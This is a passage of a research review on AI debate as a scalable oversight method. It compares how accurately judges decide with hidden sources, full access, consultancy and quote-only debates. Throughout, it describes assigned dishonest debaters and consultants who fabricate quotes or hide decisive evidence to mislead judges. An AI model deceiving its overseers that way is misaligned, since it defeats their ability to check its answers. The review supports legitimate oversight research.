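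The headline scores for model judges are also uncertain because they rest on a small sample, the same 47 questions that the human judges answered. Treating the questions as a random sample gives a score of 75.6 percent a 95 percent margin of error of about 12 points either way. If the other two scores stay fixed, debate could have recovered anywhere from roughly 34 to 90 percent of the gap. The uncertainty is probably smaller than that, since the same model answered the same questions in all three conditions and an unusually hard set would tend to lower more than one score. Khan and colleagues also repeated the comparison on 400 questions, and debate recovered about 60 percent of the gap, which is better evidence for the headline figure of 62 percent than the smaller test.

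On the larger set, Khan and colleagues also compared judges of different strength. With more capable judge models, debate recovered more of the gap and consultancy recovered less. Any figure for how much of the gap debate recovers is therefore specific to the judge used.

The ratio is least reliable when full access adds little. For example, a judge who already knows most of the facts in a set of Wikipedia articles might score 80 percent blind and 85 percent with the articles. A debate that brings the judge to 83 percent would then recover 60 percent of the gap. With 128 questions, one more correct answer after the debate would raise accuracy by 0.8 points and the share of the gap recovered by 16 points. If the blind and full-access scores are equal, the ratio is undefined, and if reading the articles lowers the judge's score, the ratio changes sign. Any report of the ratio should therefore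 give all three accuracies and the number of questions behind each.

Researchers can avoid the problem by leaving out the ceiling. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* proposes the "agent score difference", which compares the reward an AI earns from the judge by arguing for the true answer with the reward it earns by arguing for the false one. A large difference means that the protocol gives the AI a reason to be truthful. If developers are going to train models on the judge's verdicts, this measure is more relevant than a comparison with the ceiling. It also doesn't require anyone to guess how well a person would have read the story. But it doesn't measure how often the judge is right, or how many mistakes a better protocol could still remove.

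### Hidden sources since 2024

Later experiments have kept the source hidden but mostly compared debate with something other than full access. Arnesen and colleagues tested whether training a model to win debates makes its judge more accurate, which earlier training at Anthropic had not clearly shown. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a small model even then, to persuade a GPT-4-Turbo judge. The judge had received extra training on human verdicts from the two earlier studies, partly to reduce its tendency to agree with consultants.

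On 433 HARD questions, the judge was 4 points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the same model before it practised against itself. The trained debaters also quoted nearly twice as much of the story. Averaged over all stages of training, accuracy was 77 percent in debate and 68 percent in ordinary consultancy, where training the consultant did not help the judge. The blind and full-access scores of 48 and 92.5 percent are not directly comparable with these results, because they belong to a judge without the extra training, answering more strictly filtered questions. Using them to calculate that debate recovered 65 percent of the gap would therefore mean little.

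*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* also used QuALITY stories that the judge could not see, with models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. It mainly compares debaters selected for winning with debaters selected for helping the judge reach the right answer. Those selected for winning did at least as well on new questions, and their drop in performance from training questions to new ones was up to 13.94 percent smaller. This comparison is relevant to producing good debaters, but it does not show how close their judges come to matching readers of the story.

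In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025), the hidden source is an image. Four vision models with about 7 billion parameters each answered questions about pictures. Whenever two of them disagreed, each defended its own answer to a text-only judge, which read their arguments and descriptions of the picture. On these disputed questions, the four models' individual accuracy ranged from 30.7 to 55.0 percent. The judge's accuracy ranged from 58.6 to 60.5 percent, depending on which model's debates were counted.

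A judge that can't process images has no full-access score. The nearest substitute is the best vision model's score of 55.0 percent, which the judge beat without seeing the images. This is not very surprising, because the judge was a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, more than four times the size of the debaters, and many of the questions required mathematics or college-level knowledge. It could combine what the smaller models had seen and reason about it better than they did. A vision model with the judge's reasoning ability might have done even better. The judge scored 59.9 percent with the best vision model as its only consultant and 60.5 percent in debate, so the opponent added little when the adviser was strong.

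Other recent debate research has moved away from hidden sources. Carro and colleagues chose judges less capable than the debaters instead of withholding a text, and used each judge's accuracy before the debate as the baseline. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) is about using a weak judge's verdicts to train a stronger model through reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

A more recent paper, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), tested the two ends of the scale without a debate condition. Model judges looked for errors in AI-written text, with and without the material the text was supposed to be consistent with. In one case, an AI assistant had searched for the cost of adding a second floor to a house and reported that the passages it found did not give one. A judge that saw only this cautious answer found no errors in three attempts.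 When shown the passages as well, the same judge pointed to a price range in the first one.

On a collection of claims labelled as accurate or not, three judges scored between 56.5 and 58.7 percent without the source and between 77.5 and 79.5 percent with it, still well short of perfect. Each score averages the share of bad claims the judge flagged and the share of good ones it left alone, so guessing gives 50 percent. The judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, yet the worst judge with the source scored almost 19 points higher than the best one without it. The gap between scores with and without the source was about 20 points, less than half of GPT-4-Turbo's gap on the QuALITY stories. An error of one point in a debate score on these claims would therefore change the share of the gap recovered by about five percentage points.

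## When full access is a true upper limit

Khan and colleagues call the judge who reads the whole story a "reasonable upper bound" on what a judge without it can achieve. This can be proved for an ideal judge, as long as the debaters know nothing relevant beyond the source. Real judges skim, forget and misread, so a good debate could help them score higher than they would by reading the source alone.

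### The data-processing argument

The proof uses the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. It states that summarising, rearranging or otherwise processing a text can't add to what the text reveals about something else. For a debate about a hidden source, the symbols are:

- *Y* is the correct answer, either A or B.
- *S* is the source, together with the question and the two options.
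- *T* is the transcript of the debate.
- *I*(*Y*; *S*) is the mutual information between *Y* and *S*, the number of bits by which seeing *S* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. If both answers are equally likely at first, there is one bit of uncertainty to remove.

The debaters write *T* after reading *S*. They may choose their words partly at random, but nobody has told them *Y*, so anything that *T* reveals about *Y* comes from *S*. Information theorists write this as a chain, *Y* → *S* → *T*, and the inequality follows:

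*I*(*Y*; *T*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *S*)

A story *S* that settles the question provides the full bit of information about the answer *Y*, while a transcript *T* that leaves out the decisive page may provide much less. An ideal judge who already has the story learns nothing more about the answer from the transcript, because *I*(*Y*; *S*, *T*) = *I*(*Y*; *S*).

Experiments measure mistakes, not bits, so the argument needs another step. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, supply it while comparing one model that sees everything with teams of models that pass each other messages. Let *P*ₑ(*X*) be the smallest possible probability of a wrong answer for someone who sees only *X*. Then

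*P*ₑ(*S*) ≤ *P*ₑ(*T*)

A reader with the source can stage the debate in private by running the same debaters on *S*, which produces transcripts with the same probabilities as the real debate. If the reader then applies the debate judge's rule, the two have the same error rate. The reader could also use a better rule, so the best reader does at least as well as the best debate judge.

Kumar and colleagues use the inequality to explain the limits of judges who lack the source. Such a judge can't recover a distinction that its input doesn't contain, however capable it is.

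The proof has little bearing on the ceilings that researchers measure. They chose QuALITY questions whose answers the story determines, so an ideal reader would get all of them right, apart from errors in the answer key. For these questions, the inequality implies only that no debate can beat a perfect score. GPT-4-Turbo's 92.5 percent is the score of one imperfect reader, and the proof doesn't rule out the same model scoring 95 percent after a debate.

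### Judges who read imperfectly

Let *R* be what a real judge takes in from the source. Both *R* and *T* come from *S*, which gives two separate chains, *Y* → *S* → *R* and *Y* → *S* → *T*. The inequality limits both *R* and *T* to the information in *S*, but it doesn't determine which is more informative. Tran and Kiela acknowledge this gap for models that lose track of long or noisy text. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) also notes that their main result assumes "perfect context utilization", meaning that a model extracts as much from a long text as from a short one.

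Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure information in a way that accounts for the reader's limits. Their example is an encrypted message. Anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so in the ordinary sense it contains as much information as the original. But a person can't understand it until it is decrypted.

Their definition starts with *V*, the set of prediction rules that a particular reader can actually use. *H*ᵥ(*Y*) is the reader's average surprise at the correct answer when using the best rule in *V* without seeing anything. Surprise here means the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule gave to the correct answer. *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) is the same quantity when the reader sees *X*. The usable information in *X* is the difference:

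*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*)

If *V* contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information and the data-processing inequality holds. But one well-chosen quote can provide more usable information than the entire story when *V* is limited to what a person can do in five minutes.

*VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 15,000 questions about PDF documents, the hardest of which concern tables in financial reports. GPT-5.4 answered 27.7 percent of these hardest questions correctly when it received images of the right pages, and 68.5 percent when it also received the tables as typed text. Human annotators had copied the numbers from the documents, so the typed tables contained nothing new. The annotators had also picked out the relevant tables, which may account for part of the gain, but the model was clearly failing to read much of what was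 on the pages.

Tran and Kiela tested imperfect reading by damaging the text. They gave an open model, Qwen3-30B, questions that require it to combine four facts, and limited it to 1,000 tokens of reasoning. The model worked either alone or as a chain of workers that split the question into steps and passed on their results. The lone model did better when the damage was mild, but the chain did better when the researchers masked 70 percent of the tokens or replaced them with random ones. Deleting tokens or adding irrelevant sentences did not clearly put the chain ahead. An ideal lone reader of the same damaged text could not have done worse than the chain, so the chain's advantage reflects poor reading by the lone model. The results don't show that debate would help in the same way, because the workers in the chain cooperated.

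### A worked example

Suppose a question with two possible answers turns on one sentence in a long story. A judge who has the whole story finds the sentence 70 percent of the time and answers correctly. The rest of the time the judge guesses:

0.70 + (0.30 × 0.5) = 85 percent

Now the same judge reads a debate instead. An honest debater quotes the sentence 90 percent of the time, and when that happens the judge recognises its importance 95 percent of the time. The judge therefore has the decisive evidence in 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5 percent of debates and guesses in the other 14.5 percent:

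0.855 + (0.145 × 0.5) = about 93 percent

The judge is eight percentage points more accurate without the story than with it. If blind accuracy is 50 percent, the performance gap recovered is 122 percent. This figure exceeds 100 percent because the judge is worse at searching than the debater, not because of a mistake.

A more careful reader restores the ceiling. Someone who finds the sentence 95 percent of the time scores

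0.95 + (0.05 × 0.5) = 97.5 percent

and the same debate recovers only 90 percent of the gap. The ceiling holds whenever the reader finds the sentence more than 85.5 percent of the time, which is how often the debate gets it across. An experimenter can't tell from the debate score alone whether this is the case.

The example so far leaves out the opposing debater. Suppose the opponent talks the judge into the wrong answer in one in ten of the cases where the judge had recognised the decisive sentence. The debate score then falls to about 84 percent, slightly below the score of the reader who finds the sentence 70 percent of the time. Even this modest success by the opponent cancels the advantage of having someone else do the searching.

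A judge could also have both the story and the debate. If the judge's own search and the debate succeed independently, the judge misses the sentence in 0.30 × 0.145 = 4.35 percent of cases. The judge then scores about 98 percent, again assuming that the opponent misleads nobody. For imperfect readers, this is a better upper reference point than the score with the story alone.

### Debaters who know more than the source

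The proof also fails if the debaters know something relevant that isn't in the source. Call this extra knowledge *K*. The transcript now depends on both *S* and *K*, and the inequality guarantees only that

*I*(*Y*; *T*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *S*, *K*)

When debaters know something relevant that isn't in the source, the true upper limit is a judge who has both the source and that knowledge. Suppose the hidden source is a chemist's lab report and the question is whether a reaction was safe. A debater who knows that one of the solvents forms explosive peroxides can explain this to the judge. A judge who has only the report sees the solvent's name but may not recognize the danger.

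Tools have the same effect. *PACE* (2026) lists external tools and separate execution environments among the ways a team of models can escape the limit that Tran and Kiela describe. A debater who runs a program or searches the web can find facts that are not in the source.

How much this matters depends on which models debate and which models judge. When Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge, the full-access judge had learned the same things in training as the debaters, although it might not have recalled them at the right moment. Kenton and colleagues had a stronger model debate in front of weaker judges, so its arguments could contain knowledge that the judges lacked. All the judges still did best when they read the article directly.

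The most damaging extra knowledge a debater can have is the answer key, because its behaviour can reveal which answer is marked correct. This happened when Khan and colleagues gave special instructions to the debater on the wrong side, which then sometimes confessed. A judge can then score higher than even a perfect reader on questions that the source leaves open, without anyone having reasoned better.

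### Ninety seconds with the story

Two studies from 2022 gave judges the story itself but little time to read it. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 experienced writers read QuALITY stories. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a tempting wrong one. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and was supported by one to three quotes. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. They did not learn which answer was correct until after the judging, so they could not leak it.

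The judges were 194 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They had 90 seconds per question and worked in three conditions: with the story alone, with the story and the quotes, or with the story, the quotes and the arguments. Clicking on a quote took the judge to the highlighted passage in the story. Three people judged each question in each condition, and nobody saw the same question twice.

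Parrish and colleagues had selected the wrong answers in two ways. Some had fooled most hurried readers in earlier tests, and some were the option that most careful readers found the most tempting. About half of the wrong answers met both criteria. Judges' accuracy for each type of question was as follows:

| What the judge had for 90 seconds | Tempting to both hurried and careful readers | Hurried readers only | Careful readers only |
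|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 68.0% | 70.2% | 62.5% |
| Story and quotes | 73.3% | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| Story, quotes and arguments | 71.7% | 71.2% | 67.7% |

The quotes raised accuracy by about 4 to 10 points. Adding the arguments lowered it by about 2 to 5 points, though Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect.

At normal reading speed, a judge can read 5 to 10 percent of a story in 90 seconds. In terms of the worked example, a judge who scores 68 percent performs as if they found the decisive evidence 36 percent of the time and guessed otherwise. With the quotes, that share rises to about 47 percent. These estimates are rough, because real judges can also find a misleading passage and answer wrongly with confidence.

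Parrish and colleagues thought the format of the arguments was one likely reason for the null result. The two writers worked independently, so neither pointed out flaws in the other's case. Mistrust may also have contributed. Of the 91 judges who answered a follow-up survey, 21 had ignored the arguments from the start or stopped using them after some proved misleading. However, judges who reported reading the arguments were no more accurate than those who reported ignoring them, while judges who read the quotes did better than those who didn't.

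The time limit seems a less likely explanation. In an earlier round with a smaller group, Parrish and colleagues tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, and accuracy hardly changed. In the main experiment, most judges answered before time ran out, with a median of 57 seconds when they had the arguments and 69 seconds when they had only the story. These limits are all very short, though, so we can't tell from these results how the judges would have done with half an hour.

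### Five minutes and a rebuttal

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of adding the missing rebuttals. New writers added a counter-argument to each of the earlier arguments. The researchers tried out 32 judges and kept the 16 who performed best after seeing the story. Judges now had up to five minutes for each judgment, a limit based on how long the better judges had needed in the trial. They always had the story and the quotes, and the researchers varied whether they also saw the arguments. Each judge answered after the first round and again after the second.

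Judges could abstain. At first the payments made it worthwhile to answer if one was at least 60 percent sure. Many judges turned out to be overconfident, so the researchers changed the payments to favour abstaining below 75 percent. The second judgments came out as follows:

| Condition | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer if 60% sure, without arguments | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
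| Answer if 60% sure, with arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Answer if 75% sure, without arguments | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Answer if 75% sure, with arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The first judgments showed the same pattern. Under the looser payments, for instance, 74.8 percent were correct without arguments and 72.8 percent with them. None of these differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant. Under the stricter payments, judges were right on 83 percent of the questions they chose to answer, both with and without arguments.

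Poor writing doesn't explain this result. Members of the research team rated the arguments and counter-arguments for four of the stories, and every type averaged above 7 on a ten-point scale. They also judged that 85 to 90 percent of the counter-arguments responded to the opposing case. The judges had room to improve, since the majority vote of unhurried readers had reached 89 percent accuracy on HARD questions.

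Parrish and colleagues suspected that the questions were the cause instead. Some questions had one plainly true answer and one false one, so the writer defending the true answer could point to facts. Others asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and both answers were partly defensible. On these, the two sides could be about equally convincing. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues later filtered out many such questions, which may be one reason their debates looked more useful. Both teams also withheld the story from their judges, who relied on the debaters for evidence that Parrish and colleagues' judges already had.

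### A chatbot with the story

In the five-minute experiment by Bowman and colleagues, questioning a chatbot that had the whole story helped hurried readers. It raised the average score of the four participants in the final results from 49 to 76.8 percent. The chatbot alone scored 59.2 percent when it answered directly, and 66.9 percent when it reasoned first and the researchers selected the best of 20 attempts. The people and the chatbot did better together than either did alone, although both had the story in every case.

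The participants described using the chatbot largely as a search tool. They asked it for quotes that contained the answer, or picked unusual words from its replies, such as "radium gun", and looked for them in the story. The chatbot's role closely resembles that of the debater in the worked example, who finds a sentence the judge would have missed, but no opponent was trying to mislead the participants. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, which real overseers could not do.

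Even so, the assisted participants scored lower than people who had read the whole story. Combining the four participants' answers, weighted by confidence, raised their score to 86.0 percent, compared with 93.5 percent for the majority vote of readers without a time limit. The speed-reader whom Bowman and colleagues excluded scored 89 percent with the story alone, more than the others averaged with help. Five minutes with the story was therefore a demanding upper limit for one unusually fast reader, but not an upper limit for most participants.

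### Long documents

No published experiment seems to show the same judge answering better after a hidden-source debate than after reading the whole source without a time limit. The closest evidence comes from research on long documents, where a search system or a human annotator picks out passages for a model. Both direct the model to the evidence, as an honest debater would, but neither argues about it.

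Sourati and colleagues tested nine models with the pages that contain the evidence, with three pages chosen by a search system, and with every page. Their questions about tables and page layouts use documents that average 102 pages. The table below gives the results for two weaker models and two of the strongest:

| Model | Right pages | Three retrieved pages | All pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 51.7% | 46.1% |
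| MUSE Glimmer 30B | 73.9% | 66.4% | 53.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.2% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.7% | 74.9% | 79.1% |

All nine models did better with the right pages than with every page. The difference was 2.6 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and more than 24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Choosing the right pages required people who already knew where the answer was, so the retrieved pages are a more realistic test of assistance. The five weaker models did better with retrieved pages than with the full document, while the four strongest did worse. Full access may therefore be a true upper limit for a current judge, even if it would have been too low a ceiling for an older one.

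Better search can still help a fairly strong reader. GPT-5.4 scored 72.3 percent with all pages and 77.9 percent with SimpleDoc, a system that retrieves pages and refines its search repeatedly. It scored 78.8 percent when given the right pages. Of the six elaborate systems that Sourati and colleagues tried with this model, four beat reading every page and two did worse. The comparison somewhat disadvantages full access, because the models read documents of more than eight pages in batches and then combined their findings, instead of reading the whole document at once.

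Smaller models show the same weakness in shorter texts. In *Beyond Chunking* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 50.71 on a measure of answer quality with 129 words of relevant evidence, and 48.81 with the full document of about 4,170 words. Marking retrieved evidence within the full document raised the score by 0.73 to 1.39 points. *UNREAL* (2026) reports that accuracy with the full text fell sharply as texts grew longer, while the same model did better with selected passages. Adding passages helped at first, because they were more likely to include the answer, but eventually the irrelevant ones hurt performance.

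Selecting passages can also remove something the reader needs. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) found that even when a search system retrieved the right paragraphs of a research paper, models gave worse answers than when they had the surrounding document. The paragraphs lacked definitions, references to earlier passages and details of method. Kumar and colleagues found a smaller loss when judges looked for errors in AI-written text. With the most relevant 11 percent of the source, a judge found 98 percent as many errors as with all of it. Placing the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered performance by 2 to 5 percentage points.

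These results suggest checking whether a judge does better with the relevant pages alone than with the whole source. If it does, its full-access score is too low to be a true upper limit. The QuALITY stories are short by current standards, so a strong model probably misses little in them. With sources hundreds of pages long, the same model may need help finding the evidence, and it could score higher as a debate judge than with full access simply because the debaters searched better.

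## What debate adds beyond the missing evidence

In a hidden-source debate, the judge gets passages from the text, which would probably help even if a search engine had picked them. But debaters arguing for different answers picked them, so the judge sees the best evidence either side could find. The debaters also argue about what the passages mean.

In the invented story about Ines, a search for "rescue ship" would return some of the pages that mention the ship. The debaters instead bring up her remark about her brother's grave and the page where she counts the days, because each helps one side. B's debater then argues that the remark was an excuse.

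Each of these contributions needs its own comparison:

| What the judge gets | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Source text | Neutrally chosen passages against no passages |
| Selection by opponents | Both debaters' quotes, without arguments, against the same amount of neutrally chosen text |
| Argument | Quotes and arguments against quotes only |

If *a* stands for a judge's accuracy in each condition, the total gain from debate is the sum of the three:

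*a*(debate) − *a*(blind) = [*a*(search) − *a*(blind)] + [*a*(quotes) − *a*(search)] + [*a*(debate) − *a*(quotes)]

Researchers usually report only the left-hand side.

### Quotes without arguments

Khan and colleagues tested what argument contributes, using GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge. Debaters could only quote the story, only argue, or do both as usual. The judge was much more accurate with quotes alone than with the usual format, and least accurate with arguments alone.

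Arguments alone did badly because nothing stopped the debater with the wrong answer from making things up. More surprisingly, adding arguments to quotes lowered accuracy, which makes the last term in the sum above negative. The same judge gained about 28 points from debate in the main test. If the quotes-only result holds for those questions too, the passages and their selection added more than 28 points, and the arguments reduced that gain.

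Khan and colleagues concluded that any free text helps whoever is defending the wrong answer, in both consultancy and debate. They still kept free-text arguments in their main experiments because people find such debates easier to read and the format is closer to how people use language models.

The comparison may not perfectly isolate the effect of argument. Debaters who could not argue may have used the space for more quotes, which would have shown their judge more of the story. A quotes-only debate is also still adversarial. If the best passages for an answer hardly bear on the question, the judge can see that the case is weak, whereas a fluent argument might hide it.

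The evidence from human judges is consistent with this. After one of the early trials, 16 of Khan and colleagues' 21 judges filled in a questionnaire, and 81 percent of those 16 said they relied mostly on quotes. In the 90-second experiment by Parrish and colleagues, where judges also had the story, adding quotes raised accuracy, and adding arguments then lowered it slightly. In their five-minute follow-up, under the looser payments, judges who saw arguments were more often confident and wrong, and less often confident and right, than those who saw only quotes, but the differences were not statistically significant.

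Kenton and colleagues infer from the quotes-only test that quote verification, not argument, accounts for most of the judge's accuracy on QuALITY. They add that people overseeing superhuman AI may not have a way to verify quotes like this. The test supports a slightly weaker claim, because it compared debates with and without quotes and did not vary whether the quotes were verified. An experiment could isolate verification by letting debaters quote as usual but removing the labels that mark which quotes are genuine.

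### Extra rounds

Researchers can test the effect of rebuttal by changing the number of rounds. The debaters write their opening arguments at the same time, so they can't answer each other until the second round. If pointing out an opponent's mistakes helps the judge, the judge's accuracy should rise from that round on.

Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds on 400 questions, and accuracy did not rise with more rounds. GPT-4-Turbo judged about equally well throughout, while GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, became significantly less accurate after two rounds. Model judges did best after one or two rounds. The researchers chose three because that was the fewest that let a debater criticise its opponent and then defend itself.

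Kenton and colleagues also found no significant effect from cutting their debates from three rounds to one, or from whether the debaters wrote simultaneously or took turns, although taking turns gives the second speaker an unanswered final rebuttal. They suggest that the opening statements may already settle QuALITY questions, leaving little to gain from exposing flaws in the other side's case. They call this a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, but note that debaters trained to win might learn to use later rounds better.

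A flat result could also come from two effects that cancel out, since each extra round lets the honest debater correct a false claim but also lets the dishonest one make another. Khan and colleagues suspect that the debater with the wrong answer becomes more persuasive as rounds go on, but their ratings of draft arguments suggest the opposite. GPT-4-Turbo rated the drafts to choose the most persuasive, and as rounds went on, it rated the wrong side's drafts less likely to win and the right side's more likely. It rated each draft against a stock reply instead of the opponent's real one, which may explain the conflict.

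In consultancy, extra rounds did make the model judge more accurate. Honest and dishonest consultants both became less persuasive with more questioning, and Khan and colleagues think the judge was becoming less inclined to agree with whatever it was told. This judge had started out far too agreeable, so it had plenty of room to improve.

The value of extra rounds is less clear for human judges. Michael and colleagues found that 25 percent of the wrong verdicts in debates between people came after a single round, and they recommend requiring at least two. But this figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the correct verdicts also came after one round. If that was 25 percent too, stopping early did no harm. In the questionnaire from Khan and colleagues, no judge reported usually deciding after the first round, and 44 percent thought that more than three rounds would be useful.

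### What a consultant leaves out

If debate only passed on missing text, judges should do better the more text they see. The results from Michael and colleagues contradict this. Consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did, yet their judges were less accurate:

| Format | New quoted characters per round | Average rounds | Share of story revealed | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
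| Debate between people | 362 | 2.7 | 3.5% | 84% |
| Human consultant | 402 | 4.0 | 5.8% | 74% |
| Debate between GPT-4 models | 127 | 3.8 | About 1.7% | 78% |
| GPT-4 consultant | 169 | 4.2 | About 2.6% | 80% |

The two GPT-4 shares are estimates based on the average number of rounds and the average story length of 27,700 characters. GPT-4 consultants revealed less than half as much of the story as human consultants did, but judges did slightly better with GPT-4, probably because it was bad at defending wrong answers.

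Human consultants did worse largely because a dishonest one could keep the decisive passage from the judge. Michael and colleagues read every consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict and found that in 52 percent, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. Careful questioning sometimes worked, but the judge had to guess what might be missing. Khan and colleagues found the same problem in 74 percent of failed consultancies. When questioning turned up no contrary evidence, their judges couldn't tell whether none existed or the consultant was hiding it.

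Failures involving missing evidence are common enough to explain the whole gap between consultancy and debate. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, judges were wrong in 22 percent of consultancies and 12 percent of debates. Missing evidence played a part in 74 percent of the consultancy failures, or about 16 percent of all consultancies. If the judges had seen that evidence and answered correctly every time, only about 6 percent of consultancies would have gone wrong, half the rate for debates. For Michael and colleagues' experiment, the same calculation lowers the consultancy error rate from 26 to about 12 percent, compared with 16 percent in debate. These calculations overstate the effect somewhat, because many failures had several causes and some judges would have been wrong even with the evidence.

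In a debate, the honest debater has a reason to quote whatever the dishonest one leaves out. Debates tend to fail when the honest debater doesn't do this. Poor use of evidence by the honest debater was the most common fault in both studies' failed debates. Khan and colleagues noticed that their debaters often repeated a quote from an earlier round when the story contained a better one. In 26 percent of their failed debates, the right answer was hard to support with quotes. For example, a character's motive may become clear only from how she behaves over many pages.

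Most of debate's advantage over consultancy therefore seems to come from opponents selecting the evidence. This fits the quotes-only test, in which opponents still chose the passages.

There is also some evidence that argument matters. Khan and colleagues found that the honest debater had not responded properly to the opponent in 26 percent of failed debates. Michael and colleagues found the same in 21 percent, or only about five debates. Neither team reports how often honest debaters made this mistake and still won, so it may not have decided the outcome.

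Michael and colleagues suggest that debate could also help because a claim gains credibility when an informed opponent fails to refute it. A judge has no reason to believe a consultant's unsupported claim, so consultants have to quote heavily. Consistent with this, new quotes made up about 40 percent of consultants' text but only 27 percent of debaters' text. Judges also learned more from each round of debate. From start to finish, the judge's probability for the right answer, measured on a logarithmic scale, grew by an average of 0.09 bits per round in debate and 0.01 in consultancy.

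This doesn't establish that unrefuted claims were what helped, because debate judges also saw evidence from both sides. A study could test this by showing new judges only the quotes from the same human debates. If they did as well as the original judges, the arguments would have added nothing.

Khan and colleagues also found that the effect of persuasiveness on the judge's accuracy depends on whether the model has an opponent. They made the models more persuasive by having them write more drafts and picking the one most likely to persuade the judge. This made the judge more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy. Debaters and consultants had the same opportunity to find better passages and improve their phrasing, but in debate this helped the honest side more, while in consultancy it mainly helped dishonest consultants.

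When judge accuracy rises with debating skill, part of the improvement may also come from finding better evidence rather than from arguing better about it. The stronger debaters used longer verified quotes and made up fewer quotes.

### Judging with and without the source

In October 2026, Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho reported experiments on seven public datasets that studied how much the source itself helps a model judge. They changed only what the judge was shown and used no debaters, so any improvement came from the material.

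One of the datasets, RAGTruth, consists of AI-written answers based on retrieved passages, in which people have marked the errors. Three judges read 300 of these answers with and without the passages. The researchers scored the judges with F1, which combines the share of marked errors a judge finds with the share of its reported errors that are justified. Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest judge, scored 0.217 without the passages, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much cheaper model, scored 0.336 with them. In the claim-checking results described earlier, every judge that had the source also beat every judge that did not.

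Judging ability still mattered when the source was available. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.476 with the passages, well above Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the two were only 0.024 apart without them. A study that hides the source may therefore underestimate how much a better judge would help when one can check it.

Kumar and colleagues also tested how much of the source a judge needs. For 166 answers, they showed the judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11 percent of the source. The judge found 90.8 percent of the marked errors, compared with 92.7 percent when it had the full source. This suggests that a judge can do without most of a document if it sees the right sentences, and in this case picking them did not require an adversary.

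However, the recall figure makes the selection look better than it was. When the researchers removed those sentences and left the other 89 percent of the source, the judge still found 87.0 percent of the errors, but it raised nearly three times as many false alarms. A judge can reach high recall by objecting to almost everything. In another test, even giving the judge a source that belonged to a different answer raised recall from 60.7 to 76.1 percent, while false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. False alarms are therefore a better measure than recall of how much the right sentences help. With only the closest 11 percent of the source, they rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer.

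That rise meant that one of the researchers' own predictions failed. Before the experiments, they had written down 83 testable claims, most with a numerical threshold. They tested 81, of which 32 met their thresholds and 50 went in the predicted direction. Several of the failures concern what a judge gains from selected evidence:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The closest 11 percent would nearly match the full source on recall, with no more false alarms | Recall nearly matched, but false alarms rose |
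| Removing those sentences would lower recall by at least 15 points | It fell by about 6 |
| Burying the source among ten irrelevant documents would remove at least half of its benefit | About 85 percent of the benefit remained |
| Selecting five relevant passages would improve the checking of summaries by at least 5 points | Accuracy went from 69.2 to 68.0 percent |
| Restating the source before judging would improve the checking of summaries by at least 5 points | Accuracy fell by 3.5 points |

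They also predicted that supporting material would clearly help in question answering, dialogue and summarisation. It clearly helped only in question answering, where accuracy rose by about 21 points. The gains in the other two were 2.5 points or less and could be due to chance. Attempts to use information theory to predict which questions would benefit most from the source produced correlations close to zero.

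These results make it hard to claim that a small selection is generally enough. It worked when the judge checked specific claims against retrieved passages, but it did not help with summaries of long documents. The failed restatement test resembles the quotes-only result, since the judge did better with the original text than with an account of it. In the restatement test, though, the judge wrote its own account, and nobody was trying to mislead it.

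There are also reasons to be cautious about the numbers. The 11 percent result comes from one run with one judge, and a small language model decided which complaints matched the marked errors. Kumar and colleagues recorded their predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm that the predictions came before the results. But they also reported 49 missed thresholds, which suggests that they did not select only what worked.

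### A judge who searches

These results suggest another control for hidden-source debates, in which the judge reads no debate but can search the story and read a limited amount of it. If this judge does as well as one who reads a debate, the debaters helped mainly by finding relevant passages. If it does worse, judges benefit from having opponents choose the evidence or argue about it, and a condition where the judge sees only the debaters' quotes can show which.

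The result would depend on the reading limit. The debaters in Michael and colleagues' study quoted fewer than 200 words of the story on average, so giving the searching judge a 200-word limit would compare how well the two methods select text. But the debate judge also reads arguments. A limit of 900 words, the maximum length of a debate in Khan and colleagues' experiments, would compare the methods for the same amount of reading. The searching judge could then see roughly a sixth of a typical story.

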